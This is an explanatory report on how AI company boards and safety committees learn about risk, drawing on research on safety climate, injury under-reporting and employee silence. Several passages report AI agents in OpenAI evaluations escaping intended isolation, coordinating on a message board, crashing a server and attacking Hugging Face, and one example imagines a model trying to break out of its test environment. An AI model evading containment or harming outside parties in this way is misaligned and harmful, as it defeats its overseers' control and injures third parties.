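# Safety climate at AI companies and what their boards learn about risk

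## Who oversees risk at an AI company and where their information comes from

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They have to decide whether each new model is safe enough to keep training, to give to their own employees and to release. Formal authority over those decisions lies with governance bodies, which are boards, board committees, trusts or formal internal committees that can approve, delay or stop a company's decisions on risk.

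Members of these bodies rarely see risks firsthand. They hear about them from employees or read about them in reports that employees wrote. What they learn therefore depends partly on the company's safety climate, which is employees' shared perception of how much priority safety really gets when it competes with speed, cost or output.

### The governance bodies

A board of directors appoints the chief executive, can dismiss them, and oversees the company as a whole. Directors of an ordinary company answer mainly for its shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs), whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company's conduct affects.

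In the best-known use of a board's power at an AI company, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, so their stated reason concerned the quality of the information they received. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left.

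OpenAI now has two boards, one for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and one for OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is part of the Foundation's board, and the Foundation says it covers safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. When OpenAI set up the committee, Altman was a member and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left in September 2024, and according to *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* (Morris, 2024), the committee gained authority to supervise safety evaluations of new models and to delay launches.

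The present powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) date from October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure under a list of conditions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of lawyers and policy advocates critical of the restructuring, has tracked each condition. The SSC can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a model's release, and a contract gives it the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. On these matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security", so the full extent of the committee's power is unknown.

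The committee has used some of that power. Zico Kolter, the machine-learning professor who chairs it, testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that the SSC had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. On many other occasions, he said, its requests for more data before a final review had also caused a delay, and nobody had pushed back.

At Anthropic, which became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026, a trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that a US company makes before it sells shares to the public, states that the Long-Term Benefit Trust has this power through a special class of stock. It also states that the seven co-founders control another special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term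 Benefit Trust* explains that the trust exists because public benefit corporation (PBC) status permits directors to balance public interests against stockholder value but leaves them accountable only to stockholders.

The Trust is designed to have five trustees. They hold no equity and are independent of management and investors, according to Anthropic's (2026) announcement that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined them. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the Trust also advises the company's leadership on major decisions about AI risk.

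The Trust has only indirect power over any particular model. It cannot dismiss the chief executive; it can only change the directors who could (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO*). Shortly before the share offering, it also lacked a working majority on the board. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026) counted seven board seats on 7 October 2026. The Trust could fill four of them, but one of those was vacant, so the board had three directors elected by the Trust and three others, with the chief executive breaking any tie. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

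Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI* names Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, as members.

Companies also have internal groups that review models before release. OpenAI's is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Its role comes from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published safety policy, which sets out the tests, safeguards and approvals that different AI capabilities require. The SAG determines which threats to plan for, whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient.

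It is hard to say how firm that role still is. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower framework to comply with Californian and European rules, and Not For Private Gain found nothing in it that assigns the SAG that role. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use, and again before it goes to the public. But under its loose wording on oversight, the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC, which leaves open who chooses the determinations that go up for review.

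### Why directors depend on staff

Directors are few, and most have other jobs. Narasimhan has run Novartis since 2018. The company operates in around 120 countries, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who joined the SSC in September 2026, is also a senior technical adviser at a US government centre for AI standards.

OpenAI's restructuring conditions require the company to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time to support the Safety and Security Committee's oversight. The support agreement is confidential, so such staff may exist. Still, Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation.

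Committee members with technical expertise, such as Kolter and Christiano, can read an evaluation and ask what it left out. But the evidence on a model's risk is in test results, logs and the judgement of the researchers who ran the tests. In the summer of 2026, about 1,200 AI agents (models that work through tasks on their own) exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during OpenAI's tests, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, carrying out over 17,000 actions in one weekend. No part-time director could read all of that, so someone else has to find the pattern in it and decide what it means.

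Specialists find this difficult too. A team at OpenAI noticed agents communicating on an improvised message board as early as May but did not understand the significance. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes this as one of the basic problems of governing such companies: dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and stay undetected, and the risks are inherently hard to assess.

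In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the SSC and the SAG that those who work on safety "see risks before anyone else" (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). They were defending their own conduct and had reason to stress the importance of their work, but the Hugging Face incident supports this claim, because OpenAI's own staff were the first to see the agents' behaviour.

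Those who oversee risk rely on staff for information, so they also depend on how management organises those staff. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### What accurate information is, and how it arrives

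Risk information is accurate, for a governance body's purposes, when it has four properties.

- It is complete: it covers every hazard that could change the decision. Suppose a release report lists a model's test results and omits that the monitoring software was off during half of the tests.
- It is timely: it arrives while the body can still do something. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face, by which time there was nothing left to stop.
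- It is undistorted: the hazard keeps the severity that the evidence gives it. Suppose a researcher writes that a model tried to break out of its test environment, and the summary two levels up mentions "unexpected network activity".
- It is honest about uncertainty: it separates what the tests established from what they did not. Suppose testers fail to draw out a dangerous capability in one week of trying, and the slide for the board has "capability absent".

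These properties conflict because early warnings are nearly always uncertain, and an employee who waits for solid evidence may report too late. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation in which the agents were working, and advised that stopping it "was not required". A governance body that wants timely warnings has to accept reports that may turn out to be false alarms.

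Most of what a board knows about risk comes from management. The Decoder reported that under the 2024 reform of the SSC, senior management briefs the committee on the evaluations for major releases. Boards also learn from reports under the safety framework, which include test results, assessments of safeguards and, at OpenAI since this year, safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Management commissions these documents and usually decides their final wording.

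Information can also reach the board by routes that at least partly bypass management. An internal channel is a formal way to raise a concern outside the ordinary management line. Internal audit, a unit independent of management, checks risk controls and reports to the board. Schuett argues that it could give directors a more accurate picture of the risk. Outside evaluators are another source, and OpenAI signed agreements with four of them on 16 November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz considers the terms weaker than the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

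The last source of information is the press and public statements by others, which are sometimes the fastest. For example, OpenAI recognised its own agents' part in the July attack only after Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly.

The routes around management still depend on staff. An internal channel contains only what employees report, auditors interview employees, and journalists rely on them. The four evaluators at OpenAI may talk to its researchers and engineers, but one of them, Apollo Research, may publish information from those discussions only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If employees are afraid to talk, nearly every route provides less information.

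### From a hazard to a decision

A warning has to pass through five steps before it makes a difference.

1. An employee notices a hazard.
2. The employee voices it to someone who could act on it.
3. Managers, or the staff of an internal channel, forward it.
4. The governance body receives it in a form that its members can recognise as a warning.
5. The governance body acts on it, by delaying or stopping something, imposing a condition or demanding more evidence.

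Because the losses multiply across the three steps from voicing to receipt, a company can do fairly well at every step and still leave its directors unaware of much that its employees know. To use invented figures, if four in five of the hazards that reached each step got through it, only about half of the hazards that employees notice would reach the board (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

Outsiders often cannot tell where a warning stopped. At OpenAI, staff noticed the message board in May, and responders looked at the suspicious activity in June. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July; the company patched it and resumed the cyber evaluations three days later. It is not public whether anyone told the SSC about any of this before the attack, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose it. The committee may have heard nothing, or it may have heard a mild version and seen no reason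 to step in, and the two cases would call for quite different remedies.

Safety climate deserves attention if employees know things about risk that the board does not, if the climate affects whether they share what they know, and if the information that reaches the board affects its decisions. In that case, the climate among engineers and researchers influences decisions made several levels above them, and a board that knows nothing about the climate cannot judge how far to trust the reports it receives.

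Events in the summer of 2026 are good evidence of a gap in knowledge between staff and directors, at least at OpenAI. It is also plausible that information changes decisions, since Kolter testified that requests for more data led to delays. The objection is that a board may know enough but lack the power to get its way, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023, or may understand the danger and approve the model anyway. Christiano, who now sits on the SSC, wants the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" and does not ask anyone to rely on the committee's presence (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). The objection limits the argument without defeating it, because the argument requires only that some decisions depend on what directors hear.

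The link between safety climate and speaking up has the least direct evidence from AI companies. Most measurements of it come from other industries. Korbak and his co-authors believe that their dismissal and the rumours around it have made former colleagues afraid to speak, but they wrote from outside the company, about a week after leaving.

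## What safety climate is and how it is measured

Dov Zohar, an Israeli organisational psychologist, introduced safety climate into research in 1980. He gave a 40-item questionnaire to workers in 20 industrial organisations in Israel and found that employees of the same company largely agreed on how much safe conduct mattered there. Companies with higher scores also tended to have safety programmes that inspectors judged more effective. In a review of the field, Griffin and Curcuruto quote his definition of safety climate as the "molar and unified set of cognitions" that workers hold about safety in their organisation. "Molar" means that these perceptions concern the organisation's overall pattern of behaviour, not any single rule.

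### How employees work out what management wants

Employees receive many policies, instructions and hints, which often contradict one another. Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, argue that people make sense of them by working out which priorities they reflect. Employees learn the most when safety conflicts with speed or cost. If a supervisor tells workers to skip certain precautions whenever production falls behind schedule, they conclude that safety has low priority, even if official policy puts it first. They draw this conclusion from repeated decisions, since a single one is weak evidence.

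The same two researchers had earlier studied army units. Safety climate was higher in units whose leaders settled a larger share of conflicts between safety and the mission in favour of safety. Soldiers agreed more about the unit's safety climate when their leaders decided these conflicts more consistently.

People watch these priorities because they show which behaviour will be rewarded. A direct supervisor gives out praise, criticism and good shifts every day, whereas promotions and pay rises are rare and come late. Zohar and Luria therefore expect the supervisor's habits to influence behaviour more than company policy does.

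Suppose an AI company's safety framework requires certain tests before a release, but three times in a row the company launches on schedule with the tests unfinished and promises to complete them later. Employees will conclude that launch dates take priority over the framework. Safety climate consists of such perceptions, which can also be wrong about management. According to its chair, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee formally requested two launch delays. These could improve the climate only if employees learned why the launches were delayed.

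### Culture, psychological safety and personal attitudes

People often use "safety climate" interchangeably with three other notions. The statements in the table are invented, but they show how the notions differ.

| Notion | What it describes | A statement that could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety climate | The priority that employees think safety really gets | "Managers here delay a launch when safety tests are unfinished." |
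| Safety culture | Deeper values and assumptions about safety | No single statement; it takes interviews, observation and documents |
| Psychological safety | Whether team members can speak without punishment or humiliation | "I can admit a mistake in this team." |
| Personal attitude | What one employee thinks about safety | "I think AI could cause serious harm." |

Culture is the hardest of these to measure. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Safety culture and management* distinguishes it from a company's safety departments and programmes, using the example of two companies that both had a policy of investigating accidents. After an incident at one company, the supervisor found that the workers had behaved unsafely, warned them and updated their personal safety records. After a similar incident at the other, the supervisor looked into the production pressure on the operator. A director who asked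 only whether each company investigated accidents would not have learned of this difference.

Neal and Griffin, in *Safety Climate and Safety Behaviour*, call one person's perception psychological climate, and speak of group or organisational climate only when people share that perception. Safety climate also differs from people's attitudes to safety. A company can hire hundreds of people who care deeply about safety and still have a poor safety climate if those people see that deadlines always take priority over safety.

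Psychological safety and safety climate are easy to confuse because both affect whether people speak up. On a team that tests models before release, for example, the lead might thank anyone who questions the lead's methods or admits to botching an experiment. If that team asked for more time before four launches in the past year and all four went ahead on the planned date, it has high psychological safety but a poor safety climate. Its members will probably keep discussing hazards with each other, but they have little reason to ask for more time again. The opposite also occurs when a manager readily stops launches but ridicules anyone who makes a mistake, so people hide errors that would have justified stopping a launch.

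Safety climate and psychological safety are also separately linked to reporting. In *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, a rise of one standard deviation in safety climate was associated with 23% less under-reporting. Psychological safety was associated with 13% less. Recent biosafety training, which 85% of the nurses had attended, made no detectable difference.

### Questionnaires, levels and agreement

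Researchers measure safety climate with questionnaires. Zohar and Luria, for example, used two to survey 3,952 production workers in 401 work groups at 36 factories in the metal, food, plastics and chemical industries. One questionnaire covered top management and the other covered the direct supervisor. Each had 16 statements in its final form, and workers rated them from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree).

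Several statements explicitly describe a conflict, such as whether the supervisor "refuses to ignore safety rules when work falls behind schedule". Others cover whether top management corrects hazards even when this is costly, considers safety when it sets production schedules, and gives safety staff the power they need. A few concern only talk, such as whether management holds safety-awareness events. In the factories, workers who gave high ratings for talk also gave high ratings for action, so Zohar and Luria combined all 16 statements into one score. The two ratings may not match at an AI company that publishes a lot about safety, so anyone adapting the questionnaire should check the two kinds of statement separately.

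How the survey was run matters as much as its wording. Workers answered anonymously during working hours, researchers collected the forms immediately, and management could not find out who had taken part. The response rate was 88%. Even so, workers were reluctant to answer negatively worded statements in the supervisor questionnaire, apparently because they were still wary of criticising a boss, so the researchers left those statements out.

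There are two questionnaires because a company has more than one climate. Top management sets policies, but supervisors have discretion in carrying them out, so climate differs between work groups in the same factory. On the five-point scale, the standard deviation between groups within a company averaged 0.60. Company climate and group climate correlated at only 0.41, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. When a group's climate differed markedly from the company's, the group's was higher in 84% of cases. Zohar and Luria infer that top management tolerates supervisors who are stricter about safety than the company is, perhaps only if this does not cost too much.

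Before researchers average the answers of a group, they check that its members agree. Otherwise the average describes nobody's experience and there is no shared perception to speak of. A common index of agreement, for a single question on a five-point scale, is

r_wg = 1 − s²/2

Here s² is the variance of the group's answers, and 2 is the variance expected if people ticked the five boxes at random. If everyone gives the same answer, the index is 1. A variance of 0.5 gives an index of 0.75, just above the usual threshold of 0.70. Zohar and Luria used a version of the index for several questions and found a median of 0.80 within work groups and 0.84 within companies. They also checked that groups differed from one another, since a question that gets the same answer in every group can't be used to distinguish a good climate from a bad one.

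The average score is the level of the climate, and the degree of agreement is its strength. Suppose ten employees of one company all rate management's commitment to safety at 3. At another company, five product engineers rate it at 5 and five safety researchers rate it at 1. Both companies average 3, but only at the first do employees share a climate. A board that saw only the second company's average would not learn that the safety researchers, who are closest to the risks, have little confidence in management's commitment to safety.

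Safety climate ratings also depend on who is surveyed. In a survey of 266 workers, 55 supervisors and 32 site managers at 26 Colombian construction companies, the managers rated the safety climate higher than the supervisors and workers did. Directors who hear mainly from senior managers may therefore get too favorable a picture, even if no one lies to them.

### Climate and accidents

A climate score is useful only if it is related to what happens at work. Zohar and Luria tested this using observers rather than workers' own accounts. In the three months after the survey, the observers visited each work group seven times at random moments and recorded the percentage of behaviour that was safe. This percentage correlated with the group's climate at 0.38, so differences in climate statistically account for about 14% of the differences in behaviour. An inspector's audit of physical hazards correlated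 with company-level climate at 0.46.

Company climate also predicted behaviour in the work groups, but only through each group's own climate. Its effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for group climate. If AI companies work the same way, a chief executive's sincere commitment to safety will affect engineers mainly through how their team leads act on it.

The evidence on injuries is broader but harder to interpret. The meta-analysis *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus et al., 2010) found that perceived management commitment to safety was the most robust predictor of injuries among the components of climate. But many of the studies it pooled measured climate after the injuries had happened. It also found that, at the level of the organisation, injuries predicted climate better than climate predicted injuries. This is a serious problem for the simple view that a good climate prevents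 accidents, because an accident can itself convince employees that management does not care about safety.

Some studies address this by comparing survey answers with incidents both before and after the survey. In *Leading and lagging*, Payne and colleagues (2010) matched a survey on process safety, which concerns fires, explosions and chemical releases, with each site's incident records for the year before and the year after. Perceptions of good routine housekeeping were related to environmental incidents in both years. Scores on a newer scale by Beus and colleagues (2019) were also related, as expected, to incidents that companies recorded before and after the survey. Neither result proves causation, but both are harder to explain as only the effect of past accidents on survey answers.

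Experiments provide stronger evidence. Kath, Magley and Marmet (2009) describe a 2002 intervention in which Zohar changed how supervisors monitored and rewarded safe work. Workers used ear plugs more and had fewer minor injuries, and the results were still fairly stable five months later. In a later field experiment, Zohar and a colleague gave supervisors feedback on what their workers had heard from them in recent conversations. Safety climate and independent audit scores changed significantly in the groups whose supervisors received feedback, but not in the control group. Safety behaviour changed in both groups, so the feedback may not fully explain that change.

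Nearly all of this research has two further problems. When the same employees report both the safety climate and their own accidents, resentful ones may rate the climate poorly and also report more accidents, creating a correlation where there is none. Industries also differ in how dangerous the work is, and *The relationship between safety climate and injury rates across industries* (2006) points out that earlier studies rarely adjusted for this. Using company accident records avoids the first problem, but the quality of those records depends on the company's willingness to keep them.

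### Injuries missing from the records

Tahira Probst, a psychologist at Washington State University, has spent much of her career studying workers' willingness to report injuries. According to the university's *Accident under reporting and safety climate*, workers may not tell their employer about an injury, and employers may not pass on the injuries that workers do report.

Her best-known study, with Brubaker and Barsotti in 2008, covered 37 construction companies. According to *Construction Workers' Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries* (Moore, Cigularov and colleagues, 2013), it concerned about 2,400 workers on the site of a large semiconductor factory. US law requires employers to keep a log of work-related injuries. The researchers measured each company's safety climate and compared its log with the injuries reported to an insurance programme that the site's owner controlled.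 According to *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, companies with a poor safety climate failed to report 81% of eligible injuries, and companies with a positive one failed to report 47%.

Suppose that two companies each have 100 eligible injuries in a year. The company with the poor climate logs 19 of them, and the company with the good climate logs 53. Anyone who reads only the logs will think that the first company is almost three times as safe. The first company would need to have about 280 injuries to log as many as the second.

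The insurance records listed injuries that the insurance programme already knew about, rather than anonymous reports from workers, so the percentages measure how many of those injuries companies failed to record. At an AI company, the closest equivalent is a manager who hears of a hazard from an engineer and leaves it out of the report. The comparison excludes injuries that reached neither the log nor the insurer, including any that workers kept to themselves, so the true share that went unrecorded may be higher.

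Evidence on the workers themselves is similar but less consistent. Probst later surveyed 1,238 employees in 33 organisations and found that supervisors' enforcement of safety rules predicted how many accidents employees left unreported. The company's safety climate predicted this less consistently. Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Underreporting of workers’ injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, reviewed 20 US studies and found that between 20% and 91% of workers had not reported their injuries or illnesses. The range is wide partly because the studies used different definitions and periods. In several studies, a supportive workplace was associated with more reporting, but in one study of patient care workers, better safety practices were associated with less reporting of injuries from needles and other sharp objects. The reviewers rated most of the evidence on what influences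 reporting as low or very low in certainty.

A poor climate probably suppresses reports in most cases, but how much is uncertain. The gap between 81% and 47% is one result from one building site, so a board can't assume the same gap exists at its own company.

### Why better-led hospital units recorded more errors

Amy Edmondson, whose work popularized the idea of psychological safety, found the same problem in hospitals. In a 1996 study, she compared medication errors in eight units with nurses' answers to a questionnaire about their teams and managers. Units with better leadership had higher recorded error rates, although she had expected them to make fewer mistakes.

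Her explanation was that nurses in those units were more willing to admit and discuss their mistakes. A colleague who did not know the error figures visited the units and found large differences in how openly people talked. In some units nurses treated errors as something to learn from, while in others they expected blame. With only eight units, the study cannot rule out that some of the better-led teams really did make more mistakes, and nobody knew the true number of errors. But it established that a recorded count depends on two things:

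recorded errors = errors made × share of errors recorded

If one hospital unit makes 40 errors and records 80% of them, and another makes 60 and records 20%, the first will have 32 errors on record and the second 12. A director who praised the second unit and investigated the first would be punishing the first for its honesty, and could expect fewer reports from both in future.

A single cause can also move the two factors on the right of the equation in opposite directions. In *Pressure to produce = pressure to reduce accident reporting?* (Probst and Graso, 2013), employees who felt strong pressure to produce had more accidents and reported fewer of them. When a company speeds up, the number of reports may therefore stay level or fall while the danger grows.

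Targets for low injury numbers make under-reporting worse. Moore and colleagues describe research by Pransky and others in which 30% of manufacturing workers had lost work time or had their duties restricted because of an injury, but only 5% had an injury in the official log. Upper management had set unrealistic goals for the number of recordable injuries. In *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace*, Pransky and others suggest that surveys of workers may give more valuable and timely information about risks than injury logs do.

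### What carries over to AI companies

The mechanism should apply to AI companies as well as to factories and hospitals, because it doesn't depend on machinery or physical injury. Engineers and researchers see which launches management postpones and whose objections it accepts, and they can infer management's priorities from these decisions.

Differences between teams may be even larger. Zohar and Luria found that detailed procedures and repetitive work left supervisors less discretion and made the climates of work groups more alike. AI research is not repetitive, and it is hard to write procedures for, so team leads probably have a lot of discretion. A good score from a company's safety researchers would then be weak evidence about the climate among the people who train the models or build the products.

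Checking the score against outcomes is much harder. A factory has enough minor injuries in a year for researchers to test whether a climate questionnaire predicts them. The harms that most concern an AI company's board are rare, may appear long after the decision that caused them, and may have several possible causes. Process safety is the closest established field, because a chemical plant can grow more dangerous for years without an explosion. But Payne and colleagues could count fires and releases across many sites, whereas there are only a few frontier AI developers.

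Hazards are also harder to recognise at an AI company than on a construction site, where a worker with a broken wrist knows that there has been an accident. The OpenAI staff who first noticed the agents' message board did not grasp its significance, and a better safety climate would not by itself have helped them understand it. Climate can still influence what people do with an ambiguous observation, such as whether they spend another day on it or close the ticket.

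Disagreement about the risks also makes safety climate harder to measure. Low agreement in a climate survey on a building site suggests that managers behave inconsistently, but at an AI company it could also mean that employees see the same decisions and disagree about whether the danger was real. One employee may think a launch with unfinished tests is reckless, while another thinks it is sensible. A questionnaire for AI developers should therefore ask what managers do ("My team lead asks for a delay when required tests are unfinished"), not whether employees think it is enough.

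Factory workers who report a hazard are often protecting themselves, but the people an AI model might harm are mostly outside the company. AI staff therefore have one less motive to report hazards, and predictions based on findings about injuries may overstate how readily they would speak up.

A validated climate survey of an AI developer would have to meet the same standards as the industrial ones: answers that management cannot trace to individuals, a high response rate, results for each team as well as the company, a measure of how closely employees agree, and an outcome other than employees' opinions to compare the scores with. Korbak and his two co-authors' account of frightened former colleagues at OpenAI may well be accurate, but it meets none of these standards and cannot show how many employees share that fear or which teams they work in.

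## Why employees speak up or stay silent

Korbak and his co-authors believed that their former colleagues at OpenAI were afraid to speak. Fear commonly keeps employees quiet about hazards, but some stay silent because they expect a report to change nothing or because raising the matter seems improper. Others seem silent only because they have not noticed a problem. The remedies differ, because protection from retaliation does little for someone who thinks nobody will listen, and neither protection nor an attentive manager helps someone who has not recognised the hazard.

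Voice means raising a concern with someone who could act on it, and silence means knowingly withholding it from those who could. An engineer who complains about a skipped test only to a friend at another company is therefore silent. The term doesn't cover an engineer who never learned about the skipped test, because that engineer had no concern to withhold.

### Withholding a concern and not having one

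Silence is awkward to study with questionnaires, because they ask people to speak up about not having spoken up. Three psychologists at the London School of Economics therefore designed an experiment in which they could observe it directly. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2019), in *Walking the Plank*, told participants that they were taking part in a study of creativity. A research assistant had them lay a wooden plank across two chairs as a footbridge, and then prepared to walk over it. Participants had read that the plank could carry at most 30 kg, although it could really hold at least 125 kg. Afterwards they stated whether the footbridge had concerned them. The final version of the experiment, with 75 participants, had these results:

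| | Concerned | Not concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Warned the assistant | 26 | 7 |
| Gave no warning | 25 | 17 |

Of the 42 people who gave no warning, 17 were not worried, so only 25 withheld a concern. In the previous version, in which the assistant sat on the plank as if it were a bench, two thirds of those who gave no warning were unconcerned. Participants in that version who felt concerned were significantly more likely than the others to speak up, but those who thought the plank might break were not. People can evidently know the relevant fact without treating it as a danger. Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI in May, when staff saw the agents' message board.

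About one in five participants in the last two versions described their own behaviour wrongly. In the bench version, most of these participants said they had given a warning when they had not. Surveys that ask employees whether they raise concerns will therefore probably overstate how often they do.

About half of the concerned participants in the footbridge version of the experiment said nothing, even though the assistant was a stranger with no power over their careers. Those who stayed silent worried more about seeming like troublemakers and felt less obliged to raise a concern than those who spoke up. The experiment shows that people withhold concerns even when they have very little to lose, but it can't establish how often engineers would stay silent with their jobs at stake.

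### The reasons employees give

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, management scholars at New York University, proposed in 2000 that silence can spread through a whole organisation, which they called organisational silence. In their theory, employees watch and talk to one another until they share the belief that speaking up is dangerous, or that it makes no difference, or both. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, a short account of this work for general readers, cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly. Supervisors are usually the first to hear a warning, and many apparently share their staff's doubts about speaking up.

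Three years later, the two scholars and a colleague interviewed 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries about their own silence for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003). Thirty-four remembered at least one time when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a superior. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up. The interviewees gave the following reasons for silence, and most gave more than one.

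| What they expected if they spoke | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| A negative label, such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 30% |
| Damage to a working relationship | 27.5% |
| No effect | 25% |
| Retaliation or punishment | 22.5% |
| Harm or embarrassment to someone else | 20% |

More people worried about being labeled negatively or harming relationships than about losing a job or a promotion. Milliken and her co-authors explain that once someone is labeled a "troublemaker," colleagues start to interpret whatever that person does in light of the label, and take even a simple question at a meeting as an attack. They stop sharing information and cooperating, and the person's work suffers. By then a poor performance review may look justified, and nobody has done anything that a rule against retaliation would prohibit.

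Many interviewees also blamed their circumstances. About a third mentioned their own inexperience or low rank, 30% a hierarchical structure or unreceptive culture, and 20% an unsupportive supervisor. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes later research in which Morrison and others found, through a laboratory experiment and two surveys, that feeling powerless plays a key role in silence.

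The interviews are good evidence of the kinds of reasons people have, but poor evidence of how common each reason is. All 40 interviewees were part-time business students at one large American university, and the researchers recruited them for a study of when people speak to their superiors about problems. Most of the problems they described were ordinary, such as an incompetent colleague, unfair pay or an inefficient process. A fifth of the interviewees had kept quiet about ethics or fairness.

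Some silence comes from rules about proper behaviour that employees follow without thinking about them. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) started with interviews at a large corporation, used a survey to check whether the beliefs they found there were common elsewhere, and then developed questionnaires to measure five of them:

- A suggestion for change will sound like criticism of the person responsible for the current arrangement.
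- One needs solid data or a finished solution before speaking.
- One should not go over the boss's head.
- One should not embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up harms one's career.

These beliefs helped explain silence beyond what other known factors explained, and they kept people from making suggestions that would clearly have helped the company. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson's observation that people sometimes experience their reluctance as "a sense of inappropriateness", without any intense fear. Such employees might truthfully say in a survey that they aren't afraid of retaliation and still not speak up.

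The belief that employees need solid data before speaking up could do particular harm at an AI company. A researcher who has seen a model behave strangely twice may want twenty examples and an explanation before telling anyone. Waiting for that much evidence is a good habit when writing a scientific paper, but it delays a warning.

### A simple model of the choice

Milliken and her co-authors compare the decision to a calculation of expected utility, in which a person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. In its simplest form, an employee speaks up if

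p × B > q × L

Here B is the value the employee places on having the warning heeded, and p is the chance that it is heeded. L is the loss the employee would suffer if speaking up went badly, and q is the chance of that. All four are the employee's own estimates, and the figures below are illustrative.

Suppose a report is worth 100 to an employee if someone heeds it, and the chance of that is 10%. The expected benefit is 10. If reporting also carries a 5% chance of losing 400, the expected loss is 20, so the employee stays silent. If the chance of being heeded is 30% instead, the expected benefit rises to 30 and the employee speaks up, even though the expected loss is still 20.

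| Situation | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of being heeded, 5% chance of the loss | 10 | 20 | Silence |
| 30% chance of being heeded, 5% chance of the loss | 30 | 20 | Voice |
| 10% chance of being heeded, 2% chance of the loss | 10 | 8 | Voice |
| 30% chance of being heeded, 5% chance of the loss, but only a 50% chance that the hazard is real | 15 | 20 | Silence |

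With these figures, the employee speaks up only if the chance that the company acts on the report is more than four times the chance of the loss. A company can therefore reduce silence by making reports safer or by acting on more of them. Making reports safer may not be enough on its own if, for example, the chance of the loss falls from 5% to 3% but employees still think that only one report in ten has any effect.

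In this model, safety climate mainly affects how likely employees think they are to be heeded. They judge this from what happened to earlier warnings, just as they infer management's priorities from earlier launches. Psychological safety mainly affects how likely and how large a loss they expect from speaking up, including humiliation as well as dismissal. This would help to explain why the study of nurses mentioned earlier found that each was separately linked to reporting.

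In the table's last row, the employee is unsure whether the hazard is real. That halves the expected benefit of speaking up, because acting on a false alarm prevents no harm, but the danger to the employee stays the same. It might even grow, since a false alarm can damage the employee's credibility. Someone who isn't unusually timid or cynical may therefore stay silent because they are unsure about the science.

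An experiment with 404 participants offers some support for the idea that people respond to such conditions. In *The sounds of safety silence*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) used the plank again, but the assistant first either invited participants to share their thoughts or told them to keep their opinions to themselves and threatened to reduce their payment. Among concerned participants, those the assistant had encouraged used about four more words from a list of safety-related terms. The effect is modest, and the list measures warnings only roughly because it includes ordinary words such as "but" and "you". The researchers also tried to make some participants feel more responsible by having them recall a situation for which they had been responsible, but this did not measurably increase their sense of obligation.

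Half of the concerned participants again gave no warning, although many of them talked while the assistant prepared to cross. Noort and his co-authors use the term "muted voice" for raising a concern only in part, for example by hinting at it. A question such as "How heavy are you?" could be a warning about the plank, but the listener has to work that out.

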